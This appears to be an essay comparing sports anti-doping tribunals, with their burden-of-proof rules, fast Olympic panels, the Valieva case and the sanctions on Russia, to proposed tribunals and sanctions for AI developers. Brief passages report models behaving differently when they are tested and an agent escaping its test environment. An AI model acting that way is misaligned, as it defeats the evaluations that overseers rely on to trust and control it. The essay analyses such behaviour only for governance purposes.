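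After that the burden of proof moves to the athlete. The ban for a steroid, or any other drug that athletes rarely take by accident, starts at four years. Athletes who show how the drug got into their body, and that they did not take it intentionally, get two years. The ban is shorter if they were barely careless, and there is none if they were not careless at all. The 2027 Code leaves athletes who cannot identify the source only the "narrowest of corridors", which requires reliable scientific evidence that the result doesn't fit deliberate use. A record of negative tests, a lack of motive and the athlete's own word are not enough.

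When the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. Suppose panels hear 100 such cases, and half of the athletes doped on purpose. If athletes have to prove they did not dope on purpose, all 100 get four-year bans, including the 50 who did not. If the agency has to prove intent, all 100 avoid the four-year ban, including the 50 who doped on purpose.

| Rule | Wrongful convictions | Wrongful clearances |
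|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for what is in the sample | More, because accidental exposure counts as a violation | Fewer, because denying intent does not help |
| Presumption in favour of the laboratory | Slightly more, because the athlete has to find the error | Fewer, because harmless lapses do not void a result |
| B sample | Fewer | Slightly more, if the second test fails for technical reasons |
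| Comfortable satisfaction | Fewer than under a balance of probability | More, mainly in cases without a positive test |
| Athlete's burden on intent | More, above all when nobody can find the source | Fewer |
| Outside expert before an agency drops a positive test (from 2027) | Little change | Fewer |

The use of an expert, shown in the last row, is the reform that followed the Chinese swimmers' case. The 2027 Code makes it binding in one useful respect, since the agency must still notify the athlete, and WADA and others can appeal directly to CAS against a decision to drop the case.

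Laboratory error is probably a smaller danger to innocent athletes than unknowingly taking a banned drug. Laboratories reported about 2,300 positive findings from 288,865 samples in 2023. If they wrongly reported one clean sample in 100,000, about three of those findings would be false, and the B bottle might expose some of them. Cases in which the drug was present but the athlete never knowingly took it are harder, and they are more common now that instruments can find traces too small to have any effect. Triathlon Magazine's *Contamination* reports that the subject came up repeatedly when WADA approved the new Code in December 2025. Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* explains that the new edition replaces the category of "contaminated products" with a wider one, "contaminated source", so more athletes can ask for a shorter ban, though they still have to identify the source.

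### Suspensions and the 24-hour panel

A full case takes months, so the Code provides for provisional suspensions. A positive test for a steroid or a similar drug brings an automatic suspension as soon as the agency notifies the athlete. For other substances, the agency can choose whether to suspend. Under the 2021 Code, an athlete could get an automatic suspension lifted by showing that a contaminated product was the likely cause. The 2027 Code adds other grounds, such as a likely finding of no fault. It defines "likely" as a well-founded assertion, a somewhat lower standard than a balance of probability. The athlete must ask the agency to lift the suspension before going to CAS, where a single arbitrator will decide.

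CAS works even faster during the Olympics. It has set up a temporary panel, the Ad Hoc Division, at every Games since Atlanta in 1996. Arbitrators stay on call, the service is free, and the panel aims to rule within 24 hours of the application. In *The 48 Hours That Can Change the World Cup*, Favero Vaughn, Tavares da Silva and colleagues (2026) count more than a hundred Olympic cases since 1996.

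CAS has offered a fast tribunal like its Olympic one at men's football World Cups since 2006, with a 48-hour limit, but no published award from any of them has been found. At the Olympics, an athlete can skip a federation's internal appeals if they would take too long. At the World Cup, a player must finish FIFA's own process first. Luis Suárez of Uruguay was banned during the 2014 tournament, but FIFA's appeal bodies finished with his case only after Uruguay had gone home. CAS ruled a month after the final, through its ordinary procedure. A fast tribunal can't resolve a dispute in time if a slower body beneath it controls when the case can start.

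CAS grants temporary relief only if the applicant would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, has a plausible case, and has interests that outweigh the other side's. The test suits urgent rulings because it depends on what would happen if the panel were wrong, which the panel can often judge without knowing who is right.

### Kamila Valieva

Kamila Valieva was 15 when she gave a urine sample on 25 December 2021, the day she won the women's free skating at the Russian championships in St Petersburg. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's final award in her case, *CAS 2023/A/9451 Association Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) v Ms Kamila Valieva*, describes what happened to the sample.

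Valieva's sample reached a WADA-accredited laboratory in Stockholm on 29 December. The laboratory closed the next day and reopened after 10 January. A first screening pointed to trimetazidine, the heart drug in the Chinese swimmers' samples, but three attempts to confirm it failed quality checks. With many staff off sick with COVID-19, the laboratory had to develop a new method. It reported the positive result on 7 February 2022, 40 days after the sample arrived, when WADA recommends 20. On the same day, Valieva skated at the Beijing Olympics and won team gold.

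RUSADA, the Russian anti-doping agency, suspended the figure skater Kamila Valieva on 8 February 2022. Its disciplinary committee held a video hearing the next day and lifted the suspension. The committee thought it reasonably possible that the banned drug in her sample, trimetazidine, came from sharing a glass or a dish with her grandfather, who was said to take it for his heart.

The IOC applied to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's temporary Olympic division at 20:45 Beijing time on 11 February, four days before the women's event began. WADA and the International Skating Union soon followed. According to the panel's award, *CAS OG 22/08*, three arbitrators were in place by 10:20 on 12 February and held an online hearing at 20:30 on 13 February. The hearing took place well after the 24-hour target, which the division's president had extended. The American and Canadian Olympic committees,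 whose skaters had competed against Kamila Valieva, asked to attend as silent observers. The panel refused because its rules don't provide for observers.

On 14 February the panel let her skate, for two separate reasons. First, it thought the Code had a gap, because the rules on provisional suspension, unlike almost all the others, did not treat athletes under 16 more gently. It therefore treated her suspension as optional. Second, she met the test for temporary relief. Officials could take back any medal if she skated and later lost her case, but nobody could give her another Beijing Olympics if they kept her out and she later won. The panel blamed the late laboratory result for much of the problem, and found it worrying that athletes faced strict duties while laboratories had only a recommended deadline.

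She finished fourth in the individual event. The B sample confirmed the result in March, RUSADA charged her on 22 September, and the disciplinary committee heard her on 14 December. On 24 January 2023 it found that she was not at fault. RUSADA, the skating union and WADA all appealed that February, and CAS gave its final ruling on 29 January 2024. The temporary ruling had taken less than three days, and the final one came 714 days later.

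Valieva accepted during the hearing that the laboratory's analysis was valid, so the panel had to decide only how the drug got into her body. She suggested that it could have come from her grandfather's pills, a contaminated medicine or sabotage. Her team had no prescription or other document showing that her grandfather took the drug. Her sample contained about 2.1 nanograms per millilitre, which could have been left by a larger dose a week or so earlier or by a tiny accidental one. Her own expert conceded that the science supported both equally. The arbitrators found her honest and believable, but they banned her for four years because she had the burden of proof and her word was not enough to settle evenly balanced evidence. They added that they had not concluded she was a cheat.

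The temporary panel reasoned sensibly about harm but not about the likely outcome. It expected a light sanction because the Code allows as little as a reprimand for a young athlete who was not significantly at fault. The final panel held that an athlete can use that rule only after proving that the violation was unintentional, which Valieva failed to do. The temporary panel had also seen no comparable harm to the other skaters, but the Americans who moved up to team gold did not receive their medals until August 2024, at a ceremony during the Paris Olympics.

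Kamila Valieva was not responsible for most of the delay in her doping case. The first-instance process took 350 days from the first notice, although WADA's standard sets a limit of six months, and the appeals took almost as long. The final panel attributed 49 days to an adjournment she had requested. To compensate for the delay, the panel backdated her ban to the day of the sample, so the ban ended on 24 December 2025. It also cancelled everything she had won since that day, including a silver medal at the 2023 Russian championships.

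A majority of the panel refused to treat her age as a reason to shorten the ban, saying that only the people who write the Code could change it. WADA has since made some changes, and its guide *The 2027 Code Companion for Athletes* promises more protection for young athletes and closer investigation of the adults around them.

### What an AI tribunal could treat as a positive test

An AI tribunal would have no evidence as good as a urine test. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Leading models reach the top scores on many tests, so those tests no longer distinguish between them. Results often come without an estimate of uncertainty. A certificate may also not hold for a system that its developer keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

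Unlike a urine sample, a model can also behave differently when it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. METR reported that the Hugging Face agents showed interest in how their test was scored, which also suggests that models may behave differently in tests.

Copying sport's presumption that laboratory results are valid would be dangerous in AI. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. Current AI audits reach at most the lowest level, where auditors depend heavily on information from the company. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A tribunal that presumed today's evaluations valid would therefore partly be presuming that the developer had told the evaluators the truth.

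Even a test run honestly can mislead if dangerous models are rare. Suppose developers submit 20 models in a year, two of which are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average it would flag 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones, so fewer than half of its warnings would be right, which would not meet even a balance of probability. If the tribunal required a second, independent test to agree, about 88% of the remaining warnings would be right, which is probably enough for comfortable satisfaction. But the two tests together would miss 36% of the dangerous models instead of 20%. The gain also depends on the tests being independent, because running the same flawed test twice can repeat the same error, just as a laboratory with a dirty instrument can get both of an athlete's samples wrong.

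A demonstration would be much stronger evidence than a score. If an evaluator gets a model to break into a realistic test network without help, records every step, and another team repeats it, it is hard to dispute that the model can do it. Failing to demonstrate the ability proves far less, because the evaluator may not have found the right tools or instructions. Sport has the same problem with negative drug tests, which riders on the 1998 Festina cycling team had passed while doping.

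The tribunal would need a counterpart to the B bottle, the part of an athlete's sample kept sealed for a confirmation test. The developer could deposit an exact copy of the tested version with an outside custodian, along with the test logs. Both sides' experts could then repeat the test months later on the model in dispute. If the developer had changed the model since, the old finding would not automatically apply to the new version, but the developer would have to show that the change mattered.

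An adjudicator would also have to consider safeguards, because a model that can plan a cyberattack may be safe enough to release if its safeguards reliably stop customers from using it that way. The burden of proof could shift as it does under doping rules, so that once independent evaluators have demonstrated the dangerous ability, the developer has to prove that its safeguards work. This would be fairer to a developer than the same rule is to an athlete, because a developer has logs, engineers, and the model itself, whereas Valieva could not reconstruct what had been in a glass weeks earlier.

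The developer might still try to withhold the evidence, as California alleges OpenAI did with its subpoena. Under the Code, a panel may hold it against an athlete who refuses to appear at the hearing and answer questions. An AI tribunal should be able to do the same to a company that withholds logs.

### Missed tests and missing reports

Sport also has a way to catch dopers without a laboratory. Top athletes must tell the agency where testers can find them. Any combination of three missed tests or failures to file that information within 12 months is a violation, even if all the athlete's samples were clean. The ban is two years, which a panel can cut to one if the athlete was less to blame. WADA insists that these are not just "paperwork violations", because agencies have to be able to find athletes to catch those who dope.

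AI has many potential violations like this. A developer might miss California's 15-day deadline for filing an incident report, skip a test its own framework promised, or release a new model without publishing its risk tier. A tribunal could decide most such cases from documents alone, including the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI, and the standard of comfortable satisfaction would be easy to meet.

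Cases over skipped safety tests are worth pursuing even when the model turns out to be harmless, because skipping a test for loss of control removes evidence that a harder case would need. If the penalty for skipping were lighter than the penalty for failing, a developer worried about the result would have a reason to skip. Sport has not fully solved this problem. The ban for missed tests is shorter than the four-year ban for steroids, although an athlete who deliberately evades a tester also faces four years. An AI tribunal could treat a skipped test as a failed one until the developer runs it.

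The hard cases are those in which every report arrived on time but the parties disagree about whether the model is too dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single day's result. That would turn part of the dispute into easier questions, such as whether the developer monitors its agents and who can shut them down. But a developer can follow a good process and still build something dangerous. In the disputes that remain, the tribunal should probably decide what conditions make a release acceptable rather than pronounce a model safe.

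### Clocks for a model release

Under the Frontier AI Standards Body that Demis Hassabis has proposed, developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release for tests of its cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. That is much longer than an Olympic panel gets, but short for finding out what a new model can do. It also matters what happens if the review is unfinished after 30 days. If the developer can release the model anyway, it gains from answering questions slowly. If it must wait, an understaffed reviewer could block every release without making a finding.

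In September, Governor Newsom signed an order giving a working group two months to suggest ways of strengthening California's AI safety laws. In a letter sent on 15 October, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators report risks to the state attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if there were a near-term risk of catastrophic harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it. OpenAI's letter, sent five days later, supported shutdown controls and safety auditors based inside companies, but not court orders to block models.

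An advantage of Anthropic's plan over the 30-day review is that a court could also act on a model that the developer uses only internally. This matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any release. The plan's weakness is that several people must act first, while the model stays in use. An evaluator must find the danger and report it, and the attorney general must agree and go to court. A judge new to the subject would then have to assess "near-term risk" from contested evidence.

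| Interim power | What happens to the model while the dispute continues | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review of up to 30 days before release | The developer holds it back until the review ends | Someone must decide what happens if the review runs late |
| Court order at the attorney general's request | It stays in use until a judge orders a pause | Several people must act before anything stops |
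| Automatic suspension, as in doping | The developer withdraws it after an adverse finding | A false alarm stops a safe model |
| Release under safeguards during an appeal | Selected customers use it under monitoring, with risky functions off | It fails if the safeguards fail |

Release under safeguards would come closest to what the Beijing panel did, and the test for temporary relief shows when it makes sense. A developer that waits a month for its appeal loses sales and perhaps its lead over a rival, but money can make up for much of that, whereas nothing could replace Valieva's Olympics. If a dangerous model is released, the harm to the public may be permanent. So the balance usually favours caution more than it did in Beijing.

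How tightly a panel should restrict a model while a case is pending depends on whether the model can be withdrawn after release. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can cut off a customer or turn off a single agent, the kinds of narrow controls that Anthropic supports in its letter. A panel could allow the release of such a model to a limited group, with an order to shut it down if monitors see specified warning signs. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the files that anyone can download to run it, no later ruling can recall them. A panel should not allow publication while a serious case is pending. Evidence as strong as a repeated demonstration of a catastrophic ability would justify an automatic suspension, but a single high test score would not.

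The timetable should cover the final ruling as well as the temporary one. A developer and the reviewer might have 30 days for the tests, an emergency panel two more days to decide on temporary conditions, and a full panel another 30 to hear the merits, for a total of 62 days. Even this would be slow at the pace of recent releases, but a process like Valieva's would end about two years after most customers had moved to newer models. The emergency panel could send complicated questions to the full panel, as at the World Cup. A developer or the attorney general should be able to go to the emergency panel without first finishing internal appeals, which the World Cup process required.

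Without a time limit, a temporary ruling made in two days could govern a model for its whole commercial life. The temporary order should therefore lapse if the full panel misses its deadline, unless the party that benefits from the delay caused it. Restrictions would continue if the developer was late with its logs, but would end if the reviewer ran out of time. If a dangerous ability had already been demonstrated, the panel could extend the order once, for a fixed number of days and with published reasons.

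## Exclusion as the source of power

A fast ruling achieves little if the loser can ignore it. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) has no police force, yet athletes and federations nearly always obey its awards because competition organizers can refuse entry to anyone who disobeys. The same threat makes athletes accept the court's jurisdiction before any dispute arises, and exclusion is also the punishment if they lose.

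### How the Code binds sport and governments

The World Anti-Doping Code is a private document that about 700 sports organisations have signed. The IOC admits a sport to the Olympics only if the sport's federation adopts the Code. The federation then imposes it on its national members, which impose it on athletes as a condition of holding a licence or entering a competition. Cycling's federation, one of the last holdouts, accepted the first Code shortly before the 2004 Athens Olympics, after the IOC had made clear that sports that rejected the Code would lose their place in the Games.

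Governments cannot sign a private code, so they joined the UNESCO convention. In that treaty they "undertake to take appropriate measures", which is a promise to try. Pavot notes that UNESCO can neither compel a government to act nor sanction one that does nothing. States report every two years, and their actions vary widely, partly because anti-doping work is expensive. Attempts to strengthen the treaty since the Sochi scandal have failed, although an expert group is now working on a protocol.

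No court will punish a government for neglecting the treaty, but sports bodies can apply some pressure. The Code requires the IOC to accept Olympic bids only from countries that have ratified the treaty, and WADA can ask for a country's athletes to compete without their flag. The country's anthem may also be barred from the Games.

### The leagues and the Enhanced Games

The big American professional leagues stay outside the Code because they don't need the Olympics. They own the competitions their players most want to win. Club owners and players' unions negotiate the drug rules themselves, and the penalties are much lighter. Baseball suspends a player for 80 games, about half a season, for a first steroid violation, compared with four years under the Code. Hockey players who went to the 2026 Winter Olympics came under the Code for that tournament, then returned to a league where the suspension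 for a first violation is 20 games.

The unions have a real say in these rules, a power Olympic athletes mostly lack. But either the league or the union can dismiss the arbitrator they jointly hire. In 2012 baseball's arbitrator, Shyam Das, overturned the suspension of Ryan Braun, one of the sport's best players, and the league dismissed Das less than three months later.

The Enhanced Games are a more direct challenge, because they let competitors use some performance-enhancing drugs. The first edition, scheduled for 24 May 2026, offered $250,000 for each event won and bonuses of up to $1 million, according to Stanford Law School. Few Olympic swimmers or sprinters earn that much in a year. The organisers promised medical screening and called the Games the safest sporting event in history, while WADA called them dangerous and irresponsible.

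World Aquatics, the swimming federation, adopted a rule in 2025 that lets it exclude anyone who competes in, coaches at or promotes an event that allows doping. The organisers of one such event sued for $800 million, arguing that the federation was using its monopoly to crush a rival, and a federal judge in New York dismissed the case that November. Under the rule, a swimmer who has never taken a drug could be barred from the world championships for working at the rival event. An organisation with that much power over people's livelihoods needs a judge it doesn't control. That power weakens whenever someone else offers athletes a good living.

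### Russia before Rio

Less than three weeks before the 2016 Olympics, Richard McLaren confirmed that Russian officials had run the doping scheme that informants had exposed. WADA's executive committee urged the IOC to consider refusing every Russian entry. The IOC declined, and on 24 July it left each sport's federation to decide on Russian entries. IOC president Thomas Bach argued that individual athletes should not be punished for what their government had done.

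Twenty-eight federations then judged the same evidence in about ten days. Judo admitted all its Russians, and weightlifting admitted none. The athletics federation, which had suspended its Russian member the previous November, let in only Darya Klishina, a long jumper who trained in Florida. About 280 of the 389 athletes Russia had named competed in Rio, and Russia still finished fourth in the medal table. The International Paralympic Committee excluded the whole Russian team from the Paralympics that September.

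CAS upheld both the athletics ban and the Paralympic ban. It rejected an IOC condition that would have barred any Russian with a past doping ban, even a fully served one, because those athletes had no chance to defend themselves. CAS therefore let a sports body exclude a national member for running a corrupt system, but not punish a person twice for the same offence.

The IOC has a decent argument for its position, since some Russian athletes were surely clean. But a full ban would also have hurt the IOC, because the Games would have lost a major sporting power and the government that hosted the previous Winter Games would have been furious. It is much harder for an organiser to exclude a country that helps make the event worth watching than to exclude one sprinter, whose absence does the organiser no harm.

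### The Moscow data

WADA declared RUSADA, Russia's anti-doping agency, non-compliant in November 2015. Reinstatement required Russia to publicly accept McLaren's findings and open the Moscow laboratory, which investigators had sealed. Russia had done neither by September 2018, but WADA's executive committee reinstated RUSADA anyway, by nine votes to two with one abstention. The committee settled for a letter in which Russia accepted a milder report commissioned by the IOC, and a promise to hand over the laboratory's data by 31 December. Beckie Scott, a Canadian Olympic champion, resigned from the committee that had recommended the compromise.

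Russia missed the deadline, and WADA's experts copied the data in January 2019. When they compared it with an earlier copy from an informant, they found that someone had deleted hundreds of signs of positive tests. Someone had also planted fake messages to suggest that the laboratory's former head, Grigory Rodchenkov, had extorted money from athletes.

Critics had warned that WADA was giving away its only leverage, and the tampering seemed to prove them right. But the exchange also produced data that WADA had been waiting almost three years for, and that later helped to convict many athletes. WADA should have checked the data before reinstating RUSADA. Instead it lifted the sanction in return for a promise, and then had to start a new case to reimpose it.

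### Four years, then two

On 9 December 2019 WADA's executive committee voted unanimously to bar Russia for four years from flying its flag at the Olympics or world championships, hosting those events or sending its officials to them. Its athletes could compete as neutrals only if they showed they had no link to the doping scheme or the altered data. RUSADA disputed the decision, so the case went to CAS, where three arbitrators heard it over four days in November 2020.

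The panel accepted WADA's finding that Russian authorities had altered the data, and held RUSADA responsible even though other Russian bodies had controlled the laboratory. But on 17 December 2020 it cut the sanction to two years. Athletes no longer had to prove that they were untainted, and only those already serving a suspension were excluded. Uniforms could carry the word "Russia" if the words "Neutral Athlete" were equally prominent. Government officials could attend if the host country's head of state invited them, as Xi Jinping invited Vladimir Putin to Beijing in 2022.

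The panel gave two main reasons for its leniency. It could impose only the consequences that the Code and WADA's compliance rules allowed, and it had to keep them proportionate. It also wanted to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to compete clean, and mentioned "the need to effect cultural change". It added that this did not excuse what RUSADA or the Russian authorities had done.

Travis Tygart called the ruling a devastating blow to clean athletes. Critics pointed out that Russia sent 335 athletes to Tokyo, where they won 71 medals in the national colours under the initials of the Russian Olympic Committee. Their best argument is that whoever altered the data may have deleted the only proof against some athletes, and the panel then let in everyone against whom there was no proof. WADA's version would have put the burden of the missing files on athletes rather than on the sport.

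That would have been hard on a clean 19-year-old who had never heard of the database. The panel was right to be reluctant to presume guilt, but it had a milder option. It could have let in athletes with a good recent record of testing by foreign agencies, as the athletics federation had with Klishina, and still banned the flag and the officials for the full four years. A ban of four years from the award would also have covered the Paris Games.

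The panel ordered RUSADA to pay $1.27 million towards WADA's investigation and a fine of at most $100,000, sums too small to matter much to a government.

### WADA's graded penalties

WADA's powers against a whole organisation were fairly new when it used them on Russia. Before a new compliance standard took effect in April 2018, it could declare a signatory non-compliant but depended on the IOC and the federations to act. The standard sorts the Code's requirements by importance and gives an organisation up to three months to correct a critical failing, six for a high-priority one and nine for the rest. An organisation that still fails goes before a Compliance Review Committee of outside experts, which advises WADA's executive committee on what to do.

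The proposed consequences take effect if the organisation accepts them or doesn't object within 21 days. If it objects, CAS decides, so WADA can't impose disputed consequences itself. At first, the organisation can lose its seats on WADA's committees and have to pay for visits from a supervisor. It can then lose its testing work, its flag and its right to host championships, and finally have its athletes excluded. Each consequence should be no harsher than necessary, and WADA must state what the organisation has to do to end it.

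The lower penalties can work. In October 2021 WADA declared Indonesia's agency non-compliant because it was not testing enough athletes. Ten days later Indonesia's badminton team won the Thomas Cup, the men's world team championship, and the organisers raised the badminton federation's flag in place of the national one. The embarrassment caused an uproar at home, and WADA reinstated the agency in February 2022 without anyone having missed a competition.

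Indonesia's problems were mainly financial and organisational, so they could be fixed in four months. Russia's authorities had something to hide and could tolerate losing their flag. Graded penalties work well for getting a careless organisation to do its job, but a deliberate cheat calls for a severe maximum penalty and someone willing to impose it.

### What AI developers cannot do without

AI has no single competition that every developer must enter, and the nearest equivalent is access to customers. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, and few companies would want to lose a market of about 450 million people. But a company can leave, at least for a while. Meta withheld some of its models from Europe in 2024, blaming the regulatory climate. Control over market access also gives regulators no leverage over a model that a developer uses only internally,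 as in the Hugging Face case.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that this summer's supposedly voluntary US federal testing scheme had become compulsory licensing. He complained mainly that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. If he is right, the threat of being refused a licence makes developers obey officials rather than a standard.

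Computing power looks like a better choke point, since every frontier model needs huge numbers of advanced chips and few companies make them. A tribunal's order could require cloud providers to stop serving a developer. Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is sceptical because he thinks monitoring built into chips would amount to a government-mandated security hole and could push users towards an underground market. Export controls also encourage rivals to develop their own chips, after which the threat stops working. He is more positive about a narrower trade that gives data centres faster building permits if they meet strict security rules.

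Public contracts are easier to use, because a government can choose to buy only from developers that accept the tribunal. Losing these contracts would matter most to companies that sell a lot to the government. This also lets whoever runs the purchasing departments decide which developers to exclude, and an administration with a grudge could misuse that power.

Insurance could work like a sports licence if the law required it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance in place of verifiers that developers choose. A developer that no insurer would cover could not operate, and insurers would have a reason to be strict because they lose their own money when they misjudge a model. The size of the risk is a problem, though. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports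 that America's private nuclear insurers together offer only $500 million of cover per policy, less than the $750 million to $2 billion on a single commercial aircraft. Above that, the government steps in. Insurers would probably police ordinary failures well but struggle to price a catastrophe.

Thomas prefers compulsory membership, the option closest to how sport works. Every American brokerage must join FINRA to trade securities, and FINRA can bar a firm for good. He wants Congress to require the largest AI developers to join a similar body built from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included every major laboratory except xAI when he wrote in April. The body could suspend a model released without the required tests and, in extreme cases, bar its developer from operating. Because rivals would face the same rules, no developer would lose customers by being careful.

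The threat would be less believable than FINRA's, though. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and investors barely notice when one disappears. Thomas expects the AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. Barring one of them would strand millions of customers, greatly benefit its rivals and perhaps upset a government that sees the company as a national asset. The IOC was in that position with Russia. A permanent bar would probably go unused, so an AI body would need to rely on slightly less severe penalties.

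### Ball's safe harbour

In the same 2025 paper, Ball proposes attracting developers with a reward instead. Developers that opted in to private oversight would get a safe harbour, or protection from certain lawsuits. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish its own safety standards and annually audit the developers that chose it. If a customer misused a certified developer's model to hurt someone, the developer could not be sued in tort, the branch of law that covers compensation for wrongful harm.

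Ball's case for this starts from how the law treats other basic technologies. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company for it. He imagines a world of apes where someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should pay for everything anyone does with it afterwards. He also thinks courts handle liability badly, because juries award very different sums for similar harms and only about half the money in tort cases reaches the victims.

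A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its private body withdrew the certificate. The commission could also revoke the licence of a body that overlooked violations, and every developer certified by that body would then lose protection at once. Ball wants this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, since each would risk losing protection because of another's misconduct.

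Removing protection from every developer a body certified because one of them failed is collective punishment, which sport used on Russia with mixed results. It is fairer here, because developers can choose their regulator, while athletes can't choose their country's anti-doping agency. But it may not work as intended. Thomas points out that Ball also wants small specialist bodies, and a body with two or three members can't exert much peer pressure. If a body instead certified one very large developer and 20 start-ups, the commission might hesitate to strip the start-ups of protection for the large developer's failure. The large developer would know this, so the threat might not deter it.

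The main weakness is the limited value of the reward. If a developer sees a 2% chance each year of a misuse case that would cost it $2 billion, the protection is worth about $40 million a year. The developer should join if meeting the standard costs $10 million a year and stay out if it costs $60 million. Stricter standards cost more to meet, so fewer developers will join. A company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it gains even less, since it would never pay the full bill. Olympic athletes accept strict rules because nothing else can replace the Games, whereas a developer that declines Ball's offer carries on as before.

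It would also not cover this year's main dispute. Ball rightly keeps developers fully liable for harm from their own use of a model, since no customer is involved. His example is a model that escapes its test environment and starts defrauding people, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face. A private body could withdraw OpenAI's certificate over such an escape, but losing protection from liability for customers' misuse would be an odd penalty for it.

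Victims of misuse would do worst. If a criminal used a certified model to steal $300 million and then spent it, the victims would have nobody left to sue. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to harms below a threshold such as $500 million, but that wouldn't help these victims because their losses fall below it. A compensation fund would be a better fix, and certified developers could pay into it in return for their protection. Ball praises the American fund for people injured by vaccines, which pays about 85% of its money to victims, but he doesn't propose an equivalent.

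Ball's plan also needs a tribunal. The private body writes the standard, audits the developer and withdraws the certificate, but Ball names nobody to hear a developer's appeal. Under his plan, a court would decide whether a developer was grossly negligent, after years of the litigation he wants to avoid. A small independent panel could decide both kinds of dispute within weeks.

### Meta's Oversight Board

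Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went further than most companies by creating a body to judge its decisions. Since early 2021, its Oversight Board has decided whether disputed posts should stay up, in cases brought by users or by Meta. Meta promises to obey these rulings unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly but may refuse.

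Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already given. It put in $130 million at the start and $150 million in 2022. In May 2026 it added enough to run the Board through 2028, according to Board co-chair Carozza in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. Tolomia (2026) notes in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that the 2026 amount is not public. The trust protects the Board from sudden punishment, but Meta can quietly decline to pay more each time the funding runs out.

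The Oversight Board's record is better than many people expected. Its *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has carried out 75% of more than 300 recommendations. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reports that Meta had answered 326 by December 2025. The percentage counts a clearer notice to users the same as a change to an important rule, so it is weak evidence of how often Meta gave up something it valued. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024), the most thorough academic assessment, credits the Board with real independence and useful reforms but doubts that it has the legitimacy it was meant to bring.

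Meta's control over what the Board may decide is the larger problem. In 2022 Meta asked the Board for advice on posts about the war in Ukraine, then withdrew the request, citing safety. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without asking the Board first. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that a coalition of more than 250 advocates and groups had called on the members to resign. The members stayed, and that April, when the new rules were already in force, the Board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily.

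The members were probably right to stay, since a mass resignation would have left users with no appeal. But the episode shows the limits of power granted by the party being judged. The Board can overrule Meta on a single post because losing does Meta almost no harm, but it could not stop the largest change to the rules in years because Meta had never agreed to consult it. The Board also cannot easily find other work. *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, a 2026 Engadget report that relies on an unnamed source, describes Meta's reluctance to let the Board advise other companies.

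Europe's Digital Services Act sets up almost the reverse arrangement. National regulators certify private bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms. The user picks the body, and the platform must take part in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* (Chu, 2026) compares the two systems and finds that both give users more ways to seek redress but differ in how legitimate they are. In sport, a federation can neither refuse to appear at CAS nor ignore its award. An AI tribunal would also need compulsory participation and binding decisions, and only a law or a binding contract among all the developers could provide them.

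Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Board, argues that AI companies need a similar body. The title of her *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up before they passed the Sirens so that he could not give in later. The comparison suits the problem well, although Meta mostly set its own constraints. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel criticised the 80-page document that Anthropic published in January to guide its model Claude. The document sets out many hopes for how the model will behave, but gives users no rights and offers no way to settle conflicts between its aims.

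*What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, which two of Nossel's colleagues published in Tech Policy Press this July, makes a related point about Anthropic's trust. Directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority of Anthropic's board, which is more formal power than Meta ever gave anyone. But trustees serve one-year terms, and the agreement behind the trust is not public, so outsiders can't tell how binding it is. The Oversight Board publishes its charter and decisions on its website, and any AI company that copies it should start by doing the same.

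### Fines and other sanctions

Most AI laws rely on financial penalties. The amounts vary widely, so it helps to compare them for a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, or about $55 million a day.

| Law or proposal | Heaviest penalty | For a developer earning $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes of revenue |
| New York and Illinois laws | $3 million for repeat violations | 79 minutes |
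| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million, or 11 days |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of global turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | $1.4 billion, or 26 days |
| Thomas's self-regulatory body | Suspension of a model, or a bar | Anything up to the whole American business |

Suppose the developer can release a model two weeks early by skipping a safety test, and that this raises its sales over those two weeks by 5%, or about $38 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if regulators caught it every time. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would deter it if it thought its chance of being caught and fined that much was above about 6%. The Commission can also restrict the model, so the developer risks losing sales as well. But no regulator has yet shown how close to the maximum it would go.

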